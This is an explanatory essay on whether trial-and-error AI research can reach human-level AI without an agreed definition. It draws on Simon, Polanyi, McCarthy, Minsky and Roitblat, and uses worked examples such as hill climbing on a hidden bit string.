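# Can trial-and-error research reach human-level AI when nobody can say exactly what it is?

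## What does the argument claim?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as people across the range of thinking tasks. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces its role as a guiding aim of the field back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name. Much of the work toward it proceeds by trial and error, in which researchers make variants of a system, judge them, and build on the better ones. Some critics think this method cannot reach human-level AI because nobody can say exactly what it is.

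People make things without being able to say exactly what they are after. A cook who can't define a good soup, or say how much salt it needs or how long to cook it, can still tell by tasting whether a soup is good. She can also tell which of two failed soups is less bad, so when adding lemon improves the soup, she keeps the lemon and tries another change. After enough evenings she has a good soup, even though she still can't define one.

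The cook's case shows the difference between three things that a target may have or lack. A target here is whatever a search or a research field is trying to reach. A definition states in advance what counts as the target. A test is a procedure for telling whether a candidate is the target. A progress signal is anything that ranks failed candidates by how close they are to the target. The cook has no definition, but tasting gives her both a test and a progress signal.

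Other targets lack a progress signal or a usable test. The target for a four-digit combination lock is clearly defined as the setting that opens it, and testing a setting takes a second. But a well-made lock gives no progress signal, because a setting with one wrong digit feels the same as a setting with four. A thief may have to try all 10,000 settings. "A soup that every future guest will enjoy" is a clear enough definition, but nobody can run the test. A cook who can no longer tell when a soup is good, but can still compare two soups, has a progress signal without a test, so she can keep improving the soup without knowing when to stop.

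### Two arguments

The main argument against trial and error, which one might call the steering argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trial and error works by keeping whatever brings it nearer to the target.
2. Judging what is nearer requires a definition of the target.
3. Human-level AI has no agreed definition.
4. So nobody can steer trial and error to human-level AI.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, comes close to this claim when he writes that we have no quantitative way to estimate how near we are to general intelligence. However, he is describing the lack of a measure of progress there, rather than the lack of a definition.

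The soup example challenges the premise that judging nearness requires a definition, because the cook judges nearness every evening without one. A defender of the argument might answer that she has a definition but can't put it into words. But then "definition" covers anything that lets a person judge, and the premise about human-level AI needs new support, because AI researchers may have a similar unspoken standard. A better answer is that soup is an easy case. The cook can taste the finished product in a second, but nobody can sample the whole range of human thinking at once, so researchers rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a target they can't measure. The argument can then be revised to say that judging nearness takes either a definition or a progress signal that people have reason to trust, and that human-level AI has neither. This version is harder to dismiss but also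 harder to establish, because it depends on how good the available signals are.

The other argument, called here the problem-first argument, would apply even to an engineer who never tried anything at random. Its premises are that every solution is a solution to some problem, that nobody can build a solution before someone has defined the problem, and that nobody has defined the problem human-level AI is supposed to solve. The conclusion is that nobody can build human-level AI. TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* (2021) describes a similar argument from an earlier book by Roitblat, who holds that AI programs solve problems only after people have found the problems and represented them in computable form. The physicist David Deutsch requires more than a definition. He thinks people must understand how intelligence works before they can build it.

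The problem-first argument has some precedent in the history of the field. John McCarthy and his co-authors based their 1955 proposal on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Under that plan, researchers would describe intelligence before building the machine. Researchers now largely reverse that order, and critics object partly because nobody has shown that doing so is legitimate.

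### Why the target counts as poorly specified

It would be wrong to say that human-level AI has no definition. It has a great many. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, print a table of about twenty for AGI and related ideas, and three short ones from it are enough to show the difficulty:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."
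- François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), describes "a system capable of efficiently acquiring new skills and solving novel problems" for which nobody designed or trained it.
- The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to go into an ordinary American home, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee.

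Suppose a company trained a program separately for each of several thousand desk jobs, at great expense, until it did them all better than people. If those jobs made up most of the economy's valuable work, the program would meet OpenAI's definition. It would fail Chollet's because it learned nothing efficiently, and it would fail the coffee test because it has no body. A household robot might pass the coffee test and be useless at accountancy. The definitions differ in what they measure, so more data about the desk program would not settle the disagreement. OpenAI itself may have used more than one definition. Blili-Hamelin and Graziul's table also cites a press report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

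In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on a stylised claim that AGI has arrived, on the grounds that current generative systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He grouped published definitions by what each counts as an achievement and tested the claim against each group. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on ranked levels of capability, psychological test batteries or the efficiency of learning, and it could not be settled under economic definitions because evidence that the systems had replaced labour was lacking. The result illustrates how much the verdict depends on the definition, but it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone and used sources from 2024 and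 2025.

*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that the definitions do not converge because people use "intelligence" both to describe and to praise, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having, and people differ about that. However, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that a simple formal definition of machine intelligence is possible and useful, and he attributed the neglect of general intelligence to a lack of agreed foundations.

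The steering argument depends heavily on the word "agreed". A laboratory that adopts OpenAI's definition can try to steer by it whether or not Chollet approves. Disagreement across the field is a real difficulty, because different groups may be steering toward different targets, but it does not show that any single group is unable to steer. To show that, a critic would have to establish that the individual definitions are too loose to rank failed attempts, and some of them are. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme that grades systems by level, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and notes that the scheme does not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master to count as general.

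### Two levels of trial and error

AI involves trial and error at two levels, one inside the other, and the arguments look different depending on which one a critic means.

The inner level is training. A model is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training algorithm feeds the model an example, compares the output with the wanted output, and computes a numerical error called the loss. For a language model the output is a probability for each possible next word, and the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11, and at 0.01 it rises to about 4.6. The algorithm then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and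 shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

This procedure is gradient descent. The algorithm calculates which way to change the current version, so it is less blind than "trial and error" suggests, but it still evaluates each version and builds the next one from it.

At the outer level, which is research, people choose the model's design, the data and the loss, train several versions, compare the results, and carry the better choices into the next round. Roitblat lists seventeen things that people contribute to a generative model, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task and the measures of progress, and only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of parameters. He wrote the list in early 2025 as a criticism, but it also describes who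 does what. The outer level doesn't require people, since a program can also propose designs and compare them.

At the inner level, training has a precisely defined target, which is a low loss. The steering argument therefore applies to the research community rather than to training itself. Researchers have to decide whether a lower loss, or a higher score on something else, brings them closer to human-level AI. An optimist who points out that the loss is exact has not answered the critics, because an exact measure of word prediction is not a definition of human-level AI.

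A critic who infers that a model trained to predict words can only predict words makes the opposite mistake. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that what one can ask of such a model becomes open-ended. If he is right, training can produce abilities that nobody specified in the loss. Whether those abilities amount to human-level AI is again a question for the outer level.

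### Four conclusions that people run together

The steering argument concludes that nobody can steer the search. Critics often add further claims, which need their own support.

One version of the argument adds that trial and error cannot reach human-level AI at all. This does not follow from the lack of guidance, since the thief with the lock has none either and will open it if he has time. The critic must also assume that human-level AI is so rare among the things researchers might build that they will never find it by luck. It is also somewhat awkward to call something impossible without defining it. A writer at The Hinternet who had called AGI impossible later conceded that this verdict assumed a system able to perform any intellectual task a human can, whereas AGI's defenders would do better to speak of a system able in principle to learn any such task.

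A more cautious critic says only that success is unlikely. That opinion was common in 2025. More than three-quarters of respondents in a survey of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought the methods then in use were unlikely to lead to AGI, according to a May 2025 news report reposted on Slashdot. The usual reasons for this opinion have little to do with definitions. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects published arguments for it, such as that the methods need too much data or cannot produce rich causal models of the world. None of these arguments appeals to the lack of a definition, and AI Impacts itself defines human-level AI as machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A person can therefore accept all of these arguments and still think the steering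 argument worthless.

A separate claim is that nobody could recognise human-level AI if it arrived, because there is no test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. If nobody could recognise human-level AI, nobody could be sure that trial and error has not already produced it, so this claim is hard to reconcile with the claim that trial and error cannot produce it.

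Finally, some critics, including Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, conclude that human-level AI is a bad goal for a research field. That is a judgement about what research is for, and it could be correct even if the goal were easy to reach.

### The main camps

Roitblat is among those who think that general intelligence is too ill-structured a problem for present methods, and that progress depends on insights nobody has had yet. Deutsch and others want an explanation of intelligence first. Their most direct opponents reply that a search needs only some way to tell better from worse, and that definitions can come along the way. Some of those who expect iteration to work go further. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by AI Impacts, thought in 2017 that people might build AGI without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) takes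 a middle position, that incremental progress will come, but only after researchers make a leap they do not yet know how to make. Another group would change the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes specialised systems instead of general ones, arguing in part that a definition nobody can assess has no practical use. The psychologist Steven Pinker is among those who consider the concept of general intelligence meaningless, which would leave nothing to search for. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig have maintained since 2023 that AGI is already here.

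## Must a problem be defined before it can be solved?

The problem-first argument resembles one in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates and a young nobleman named Meno are trying to work out what virtue is, and Socrates admits that he doesn't know. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People who know what they are looking for don't need to look, and people who don't know can't look, because they don't know what to look for.

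Plato's answer was that the soul learned everything before birth, so discovery is a kind of remembering. To demonstrate this, Socrates asks a slave boy a geometry question. He draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of sixteen, then three feet, which gives nine, and then he gives up. The right length is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, which no whole number or fraction equals exactly. Socrates draws the diagonal of the first square, and the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal has an area of eight.

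Hardly anyone since has accepted the theory about past lives, and the boy's case makes sense without it. He could check an answer before he knew the right one, because the area had to be eight. "Knowing what you are looking for" can mean knowing the answer or knowing how to recognise it, and the dilemma works only if these are the same. The boy got stuck because he hadn't thought of the diagonal, which Socrates then drew for him.

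### Tacit knowledge or a test

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle but couldn't say how he kept his balance. He called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, he applied the idea to the *Meno*, arguing that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. People do solve hard problems, so they must have some inkling of what they are looking for before they can say what it is.

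The philosopher Michael Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that one can escape Polanyi's version of the paradox without tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon (1976), an economist and a founder of AI research, agreed in *Discussion* and traced Polanyi's mistake to the premise that "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". Simon argued that a searcher needs only a generator, which produces candidates, and a test, which determines whether a candidate is the thing sought. For example, someone who wants an English word with three double letters in a row knows exactly what she is looking for, but she still has a problem. She can solve it by going through a dictionary and checking the spelling of each word until she reaches "bookkeeper".

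Polanyi's writings suggest a reply to Simon. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) denied that science has firm rules either for finding a good idea or for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. If he was right, a scientist often can't write down her test for a solution, just as a cook can't write down how she tells when a soup is good. Simon's answer to the dilemma still holds, because a test doesn't have to be put into words. But his answer doesn't show that people can do without tacit knowledge, since the test itself may depend on it.

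Whether Simon or Polanyi was right hardly matters for the problem-first argument, because neither requires a searcher to start with a definition. Simon's searcher starts with a test and Polanyi's with an inkling. Their disagreement matters more for who can run the test. A computer can apply a written procedure millions of times overnight, but a tacit test needs a person to apply it, and other people can't easily check how she did so.

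### Problems with a mechanical test

*The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (McCarthy, 1956) gives an exact definition of a well-defined problem as one with a test for any proposed solution. If the solution is correct, the test must confirm this in a finite number of steps. If it is wrong, the test may reject it or run forever.

A good example is factoring 8,051, which means finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give it. Few people can see the answer, but anyone can check a proposed one by multiplying. Dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on finds 83 on the eighty-second attempt, and 83 × 97 is 8,051.

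McCarthy generalised this with Turing machines, which are idealised computers able to carry out any step-by-step calculation. Number all the possible machines, and write f_m(n) for the output of machine m when its input is n. A well-defined problem then consists of a machine m and a wanted output r, and solving it means finding an input g(m, r) such that

f_m(g(m, r)) = r

In the factoring case, the machine multiplies, and we look for an input that makes it output 8,051. That input is the pair 83 and 97, which we can code as a single number. Solving a problem therefore amounts to working backwards from a calculation's output to its input.

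In principle, a solver can approach every problem of this kind by trying all inputs in order until one gives the right output. Because some inputs may start a calculation that never ends, the solver has to interleave its attempts, giving each input a few steps, then a few more, while adding new inputs. This will find an answer if one exists. If none exists, the search will run forever without showing that there is none. For example, a program that looks for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors hasn't found one yet, but that doesn't show whether one exists.

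McCarthy compared trying every answer in order to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. He thought the method lacked any notion of partial success, and that a search gains a great deal from detecting when it is close to an answer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) gives the same account of a well-defined problem and also dismisses this method as inefficient.

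McCarthy remarked that "not every worthwhile problem is well-defined", meaning that some have no mechanical test for a solution. If every problem had such a test, the problem-first argument would have a true premise, because the test could be written out and used as a definition. McCarthy's example of a problem that isn't well-defined was one with more or less satisfactory answers and no way to decide, in a reasonable time, whether the answer in hand could be better. Someone drawing up a city's bus timetable is usually in that position. She can see that her timetable works and that it beats last year's, but she can't tell whether a much better one exists. Human-level AI also has no mechanical test, which by McCarthy's account puts it in a large class of problems that people work on every day.

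In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy added that the approach hadn't seemed promising to him even at the time. It worked backwards from the test alone, without using common sense or facts about the subject. A definition alone may therefore be of little help in solving a problem.

### The architect's problem

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked how people solve problems that come with no test for a solution. He began with the features a well-structured problem would have. Several of them refer to a problem space, a representation of every situation that might come up while someone works on the problem.

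- There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- A problem space can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between.
- It can also represent the possible moves, including illegal ones that the solver might consider.
- It can represent whatever the solver may come to know about the problem.
- If the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
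- All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Very few problems have all these features, and even chess doesn't. A best move exists in principle, but no computer can follow every line of play to the end, so a chess program picks the move that scores best on some rough formula. When the opponent does something unexpected, the program has to calculate again. Simon said that choosing a single move is a fairly well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is an ill-structured one. Proving theorems in formal logic looks tidier, but a mathematician may find a proof through an analogy that nobody listed among the permitted resources. Simon concluded that almost all problems start out ill-structured and become well-structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

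His main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. There is no definite criterion for a good design, and nobody could list all the possible structures and materials, which might include camel hides or ice. The architect starts anyway, by thinking about what a house includes. It needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities include heating. He then remembers, or looks up, that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Now he has a small problem with a clear test, which he didn't have when he started. He solves it and moves on to the next, finding more of the requirements as the design proceeds.

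A drawback of this method is that a decision about the plumbing may undo an earlier one about the kitchen. Simon warned that the finished house can meet every requirement the architect remembers at the end and still violate one that was set at the beginning and forgotten. Large organisations hold meetings to guard against this. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords stated in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Naval constructors then drew up an approximate hull, engineers placed the propellers and funnels, and the ordnance department placed the guns. About fourteen departments contributed in all. The requirements usually conflicted, so the departments met to work out compromises. Each department had a fairly clear task, but the process as a whole met none of the conditions on Simon's list.

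The architect example counts against the problem-first argument even if a defender replies that "a house for this family" was a definition. If a phrase that loose is enough, then "a machine that can do the thinking people do" should also be enough, and human-level AI has a definition after all. If it isn't enough, then architects routinely solve problems that nobody has defined.

The architect has a large advantage over an AI researcher. People have been heating houses for thousands of years, so when he needs a requirement, he can usually find it in his memory or a handbook. AI researchers have no such knowledge to draw on, because nobody has built a mind before. Simon also allowed for structure to come from the world itself. He described a robot that acts on an imperfect picture of its surroundings, sees something it didn't predict, and revises the picture. AI researchers rely heavily on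 a similar process. They build a system, watch it fail in a way they hadn't thought of, and add that failure to the list of things a better system must avoid. This is much slower than consulting a handbook, and it can't reveal a requirement until some system has got far enough to violate it.

Simon was also too optimistic in predicting that AI could take on ill-structured problems without any concepts that were "as yet uninvented and unknown". Today's language models depend on backpropagation, a way of working out how much each parameter in a many-layered network contributed to an error, and researchers did not widely adopt it until the 1980s. But his description of the architect doesn't depend on the prediction.

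### Problems that nobody can finish

The planning theorists Rittel and Webber gave a much gloomier account the same year in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), which argues that public policy planners face "wicked problems". A wicked problem has no final formulation, because each way of stating it already favours some kind of answer. It also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of money or patience. Rittel and Webber thought that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. In their view, policies therefore can't be correct or false, and wicked problems have no definitive solutions.

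Flooding in Venice, which Roitblat mentions, fits the description. People could raise the city, put barriers across the entrances to the lagoon, or cut the carbon emissions that warm the planet. Each proposal depends on a different idea of what the problem is. Engineers can't settle the disagreement by further study, because part of it is about who should pay and what is worth saving.

Simon disagrees with Rittel and Webber less than it seems, because they have different cases in mind. The architect's problem becomes well-structured because a single client can say yes or no. In Venice, a quarter of a million people fill the client's role, and they don't agree. Human-level AI is more like Venice in this respect, because people differ about which abilities are worth having. Deciding what should count as human-level is therefore probably a wicked problem in Rittel and Webber's sense.

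Researchers may be able to build human-level AI without agreeing on what it is. A flood barrier can keep Venice dry on a given night even if the argument about the lagoon never ends. Similarly, a laboratory can choose its own definition of human-level AI and succeed or fail by it while the wider argument continues. When a problem has no stopping rule, researchers can't prove that they have finished, but they can still make progress.

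### Roitblat's argument

Roitblat uses Simon's distinction to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Simon's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general intelligence must be able to handle the full range of problems that people handle, including ill-structured ones.
2. AI has succeeded only on well-structured problems.
3. When a model appears to solve an ill-structured problem, people have first turned it into a well-structured one.
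4. Building a general intelligence is itself an ill-structured problem. Nobody can list the moves, because a general intelligence would have to come up with its own, and nobody can measure how close a given system is.
5. So adjusting parameters will not produce general intelligence, which must wait for insights that nobody can schedule.

His best evidence that people do the structuring concerns Bongard problems. Each of these visual puzzles shows two groups of six simple drawings, and the task is to say what all the drawings in one group have in common that those in the other lack. The answer could in principle be anything, such as that the shapes are all convex or that one shape is always inside another. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well on these problems, but he had first turned them into a picture-sorting task. The network saw five drawings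 from each group and chose which of two others belonged in the left-hand group, without having to state the rule. He had also trained it beforehand on a million pictures composed from 24 basic drawing elements.

Roitblat calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt". In another example, from medicine, researchers compared doctors with a language model that they said was working alone, but they had spent considerable time refining its instructions. He thinks much of the model's advantage came from the person who wrote the instructions, and that it is wrong to give the model all the credit in such cases.

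In 1973 Simon had addressed a similar complaint from critics, who said that the real problem-solving happened while people were putting a problem into a form the program could use. He and Allen Newell answered that, if this were true, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be difficult, since the structure would then be in place for the rest. Yet people who know exactly what a chess problem is still find the next one hard. This is a fair reply to the claim that structuring is all of problem-solving. But Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring, and that is enough for Roitblat's argument that a machine that never does it isn't generally intelligent.

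The step about moves is weaker. Roitblat says that nobody can specify the moves for reaching general intelligence because a general intelligence must create its own. This confuses the finished system's moves with those of the people building it. A music school can't list the pieces its students will compose, but it can still hire teachers and set exercises. Similarly, researchers can change a model's data, design or loss without knowing what moves the resulting system will invent. Roitblat could correctly reply that the researchers' list of moves is open-ended too, because they may need a change nobody has thought of, but so was the architect's.

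Roitblat's point about closeness is that nobody can put a number on it, and the cook never needed one.

### The mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat uses an old puzzle as an example of a problem that defeats step-by-step methods. A checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 red and 32 black, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. If two opposite corners, both red, are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

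A person who tried arrangements one after another would not get far, since the full board has over 12 million coverings. The puzzle becomes easy when one notices that every domino covers one red square and one black square. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each colour, but the cut board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no arrangement works. The same reasoning settles the question for larger boards, whereas someone who tries arrangements has to start again with each new size.

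Roitblat calls this an insight problem. Until the solver finds the right way of looking at it, he says, every attempt is wrong and none gets any closer. He thought that the models of early 2025 could repeat the colour argument because people had written about it, but could not come up with such an argument for a puzzle that nobody had solved. That claim is about particular models and may go out of date. The example doesn't support the problem-first argument, because it doesn't show that human researchers are unable to supply the missing structure. People found the colour argument. They also found backpropagation and worked out how to represent chess as a branching tree of moves. Roitblat cites these last two as insights that humans supplied to machines, and the people who had them did not first agree on a definition of intelligence.

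The checkerboard puzzle is also an odd example of the harm done by a missing definition, because it has an excellent one. The board, the dominoes and the rules are exact, and anybody can check a proposed covering in a minute. The puzzle satisfies Simon's conditions about as well as any problem does. The hard part is finding a helpful way to represent it, and a better definition of the goal would not make that easier. Similarly, the boy in the *Meno* knew that the area had to be eight, but knowing this didn't make him think of the diagonal.

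Failed attempts are also more useful than Roitblat suggests. Suppose someone counts how many dominoes she can fit on the cut board. Her best score is 30, and she can reach it in a great many ways without getting any closer to 31, so the score no longer helps her. But each time she fits 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are black. After the tenth time she may begin to wonder why, and that question can soon lead her to the colour argument. She might also try a smaller board. Cutting opposite corners off a two-by-two board leaves two squares that touch only at a point, and she will easily see that both are the same colour. So trial and error can lead to an insight even when the score has stopped improving, as long as somebody looks at how the attempts fail as well as how often.

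Roitblat explains how insight differs from ordinary search with a comparison from a 1990 paper by Craig Kaplan and Simon, in which someone gropes around a huge dark room for a diamond, then decides to look for the light switch instead. But looking for the light switch is also a search, and she will still have to feel her way along the wall to find it. Roitblat objects that current models can't change what they are searching for in this way unless people have designed both searches into them. The researchers who train the models can make that kind of change themselves, and sometimes do.

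He accepts most of this. He says that general intelligence "may be achievable", though it will need discoveries that nobody has made and that are very hard to predict, and he thinks the remaining step may be small once they are made. His argument is a reason to distrust anyone's timetable and to doubt that adjusting the parameters of a 2025 model would be enough, but it doesn't show that a research community which keeps trying things could not reach human-level AI. *Toward the Starting Line*, which also expects a leap, says that the lack of a definition isn't the main issue and repeats the common remark that people will know AGI when they see it. If that is true, people can test for AGI without defining it, and Simon asked only for a test.

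### Is "human-level intelligence" a contradiction?

A more drastic argument is that "human-level intelligence" is incoherent rather than just undefined, as Russell's paradox showed an idea in early set theory to be. If so, nobody could build it, just as nobody could draw a round square.

Early set theorists assumed that any property determines a set. If one can describe red things, there is a set of all red things. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the property of being a set that doesn't contain itself. Let R be the set of everything with that property:

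R = {x | x ∉ x}

If R contains itself, then it is one of the sets that don't contain themselves, so it doesn't. If R does not contain itself, then it has the property and belongs in R, so it does. Each answer implies the other, and so there can be no such set. Mathematicians gave up the assumption and adopted a more cautious rule, the axiom of specification. It says that one may not collect everything with a property P, but may start from a set A that already exists and pick out the members that have the property:

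{x ∈ A | P(x)}

The argument about AI is that nobody can complete a list of human abilities, because people can think about how they think and learn how to learn. Each time they do so, they may gain a new ability, which they can reflect on in turn. A machine with human-level intelligence would need every ability on a complete list, and no such list can exist. On this view, researchers should drop the phrase "human-level intelligence", start from a domain that people have already specified, such as the tasks that make up office work, and say which of those tasks a machine can do.

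The comparison fails because the idea of human-level intelligence contains no contradiction. Russell derived a contradiction in two lines. To do the same here, one would have to show that a thing has human-level intelligence if and only if it lacks it, and nothing in the argument comes close to this. Reflecting on oneself isn't contradictory. A parliament can pass laws about how parliament passes laws, and the sentence "this sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. A list that nobody can finish isn't incoherent either, since nobody can finish listing the even numbers and everyone knows what they are. The plainest objection is that a contradictory description applies to nothing, whereas several billion people have human-level intelligence.

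Set theory can't support an objection specifically to machines having human-level intelligence, because it isn't about machines. Its cautious rule also allows the phrase "human-level AI". Let A be the set of all thinking tasks that people have ever carried out, and let P be "the machine does this about as well as people do". P picks out a subset of A, as the axiom allows, and we can call the machine human-level when that subset is nearly all of A. The set A has fuzzy edges, but so does the set of tasks that make up office work.

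The argument is right that no checklist written today can cover every ability people might develop. A machine could pass the whole list and then fail at something people learned to do the following year. That is a good reason not to define human-level AI by a list of tasks, but it doesn't count against definitions like Chollet's, which are based on how well a system acquires new skills.

The word "undefined" probably causes the confusion. In arithmetic, one divided by zero is undefined because no number could satisfy the rules for it. When people call human-level AI undefined, they usually mean that the term is vague, because nobody has settled exactly where human-level AI begins. "Heap" is vague in the same way. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, and for some small piles there may be no right answer. But three grains are clearly not a heap and a lorryload clearly is, so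 a builder can make a heap without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. Similarly, the vagueness of "human-level AI" causes trouble only for machines between a pocket calculator, which clearly isn't human-level, and a machine that could do anything that any of its makers could do with their minds, which clearly would be.

Human-level AI has a further difficulty that heaps don't, because its rival definitions measure different things. The program trained on several thousand desk jobs would be well past the line on one definition and far short of it on another, so it wouldn't simply be a borderline case. A system that met all the serious definitions would count as human-level whichever one a person preferred, though it might come long after a system that met only the easiest.

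## What does trial and error need from its target?

Simon's searcher needs only a generator and a test, but a search with just those two can be hopelessly slow. Suppose a computer holds a hidden string of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and someone who knows only its length has to find it by typing in guesses.

At first the computer displays only "right" or "wrong". There are 2^100 possible strings and a wrong guess eliminates just one, so on average she will need about 2^99 guesses, or 6 × 10^29. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 20 trillion years.

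Now suppose the computer displays how many of the 100 bits are correct. She types in a string of zeros and scores 47. Then she flips the first bit. If the score rises to 48 she keeps the change, and if it falls to 46 she changes the bit back. Either way she now has the first bit right, so she moves on to the next, and after about 100 guesses she has the whole string. Keeping a small change whenever it raises the score is called hill climbing.

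She managed this without a definition of the target, and a definition might not have helped. "The string that the computer is holding" is an accurate definition, but she couldn't use it to work out which bit to change.

### Noisy, partial and deceptive scores

No AI researcher has a score as good as this one. Real progress signals have faults, and some faults matter much more than others.

Suppose first that the score is noisy. Each time she checks a bit, the computer reports which of its two values is correct, but the report is right only 60% of the time. She can repeat the check and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the majority will be wrong. If each of n independent checks is right with probability ½ + ε, then

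P(majority is wrong) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is 0.1, so the bound is e^(−0.02n). To be 99% sure of the whole string, she can allow a 0.0001 chance of error for each of the 100 bits. Solving e^(−0.02n) = 0.0001 gives n = 460.5, so 461 checks per bit are enough, or about 46,000 in all. The bound is cautious, and about 340 checks per bit would be enough. If the reports were right only 51% of the time, she would need about 4.6 million checks in all by the same bound, still far fewer than 6 × 10^29.

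Even a very weak signal can guide a search, as long as its errors are independent. If the computer misreports the same ten bits every time, repeating the checks will only increase confidence in ten wrong answers.

Suppose instead that the score is exact but covers only 70 of the 100 bits. She soon reaches 70 out of 70, and the other 30 bits stay as she first guessed them. The chance that all 30 are right is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. She may notice that flipping some bits has no effect on the score, but she can't tell from the score whether those bits matter. A string with all 100 bits right and a string with 15 wrong can both score 70. AI benchmarks are similarly partial, since each covers only some of the things people can do.

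A partial score is still very useful to someone who also has a test. If the computer displays "right" or "wrong" as well, she will see that her string is wrong and can try every setting of the remaining 30 bits. That takes about 540 million guesses on average, or half a second at a billion guesses a second.

The worst fault is deception, where the score defines the target correctly but leads the search away from it. Suppose the score counts the wrong bits, except that the perfect string scores 101. The target is still the string with the highest score. But unless she starts within one flip of it, hill climbing will lead her to replace correct bits with wrong ones until all 100 are wrong. She then scores 100 and is as far from the target as she can be, and every flip lowers her score.

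These faults need different remedies. More checking removes noise, but it doesn't help with a partial score, where she needs another source of information about the missing bits. With a deceptive score, more climbing does harm, and she would do better to guess at random, which gets half the bits right on average. Some researchers have responded to deceptive signals with novelty search, which keeps candidates for being new rather than for scoring well.

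A critic who shows that measures of progress in AI are noisy has therefore shown only that progress will be slower or more expensive. To support the steering argument, the critic would have to show that the measures omit something essential that researchers can't detect any other way, or that scores improve as research moves away from it.

### Minsky on hill climbing

Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and others, worked out much of this early in the field's history. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10^120 move choices, too many even for a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy.

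Minsky then imagined a comparator, which picks the better of any two attempts. He pointed out that a comparator doesn't define a goal, but if its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then "we can at least define 'progress'" and have a machine do its best in the time available. This is the position of a cook who can tell which of two soups is better but not when a soup is good. Minsky later called the idea the Progress Principle. In *Problem Solving*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that a way to detect progress can greatly shorten an exhaustive search, much as a person can climb an unfamiliar hill in the dark by feeling for the steepest way up.

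Besides comparing attempts, the searcher needs to use past results to choose what to try next, which requires similar candidates to have related scores. The string meets this requirement because flipping one bit changes the score by only one. If she typed a new random string each time, the score would hardly help her, and the best of a million guesses would have only about 74 bits right. The cook relies on the same kind of structure, since adding lemon to yesterday's recipe makes a similar soup.

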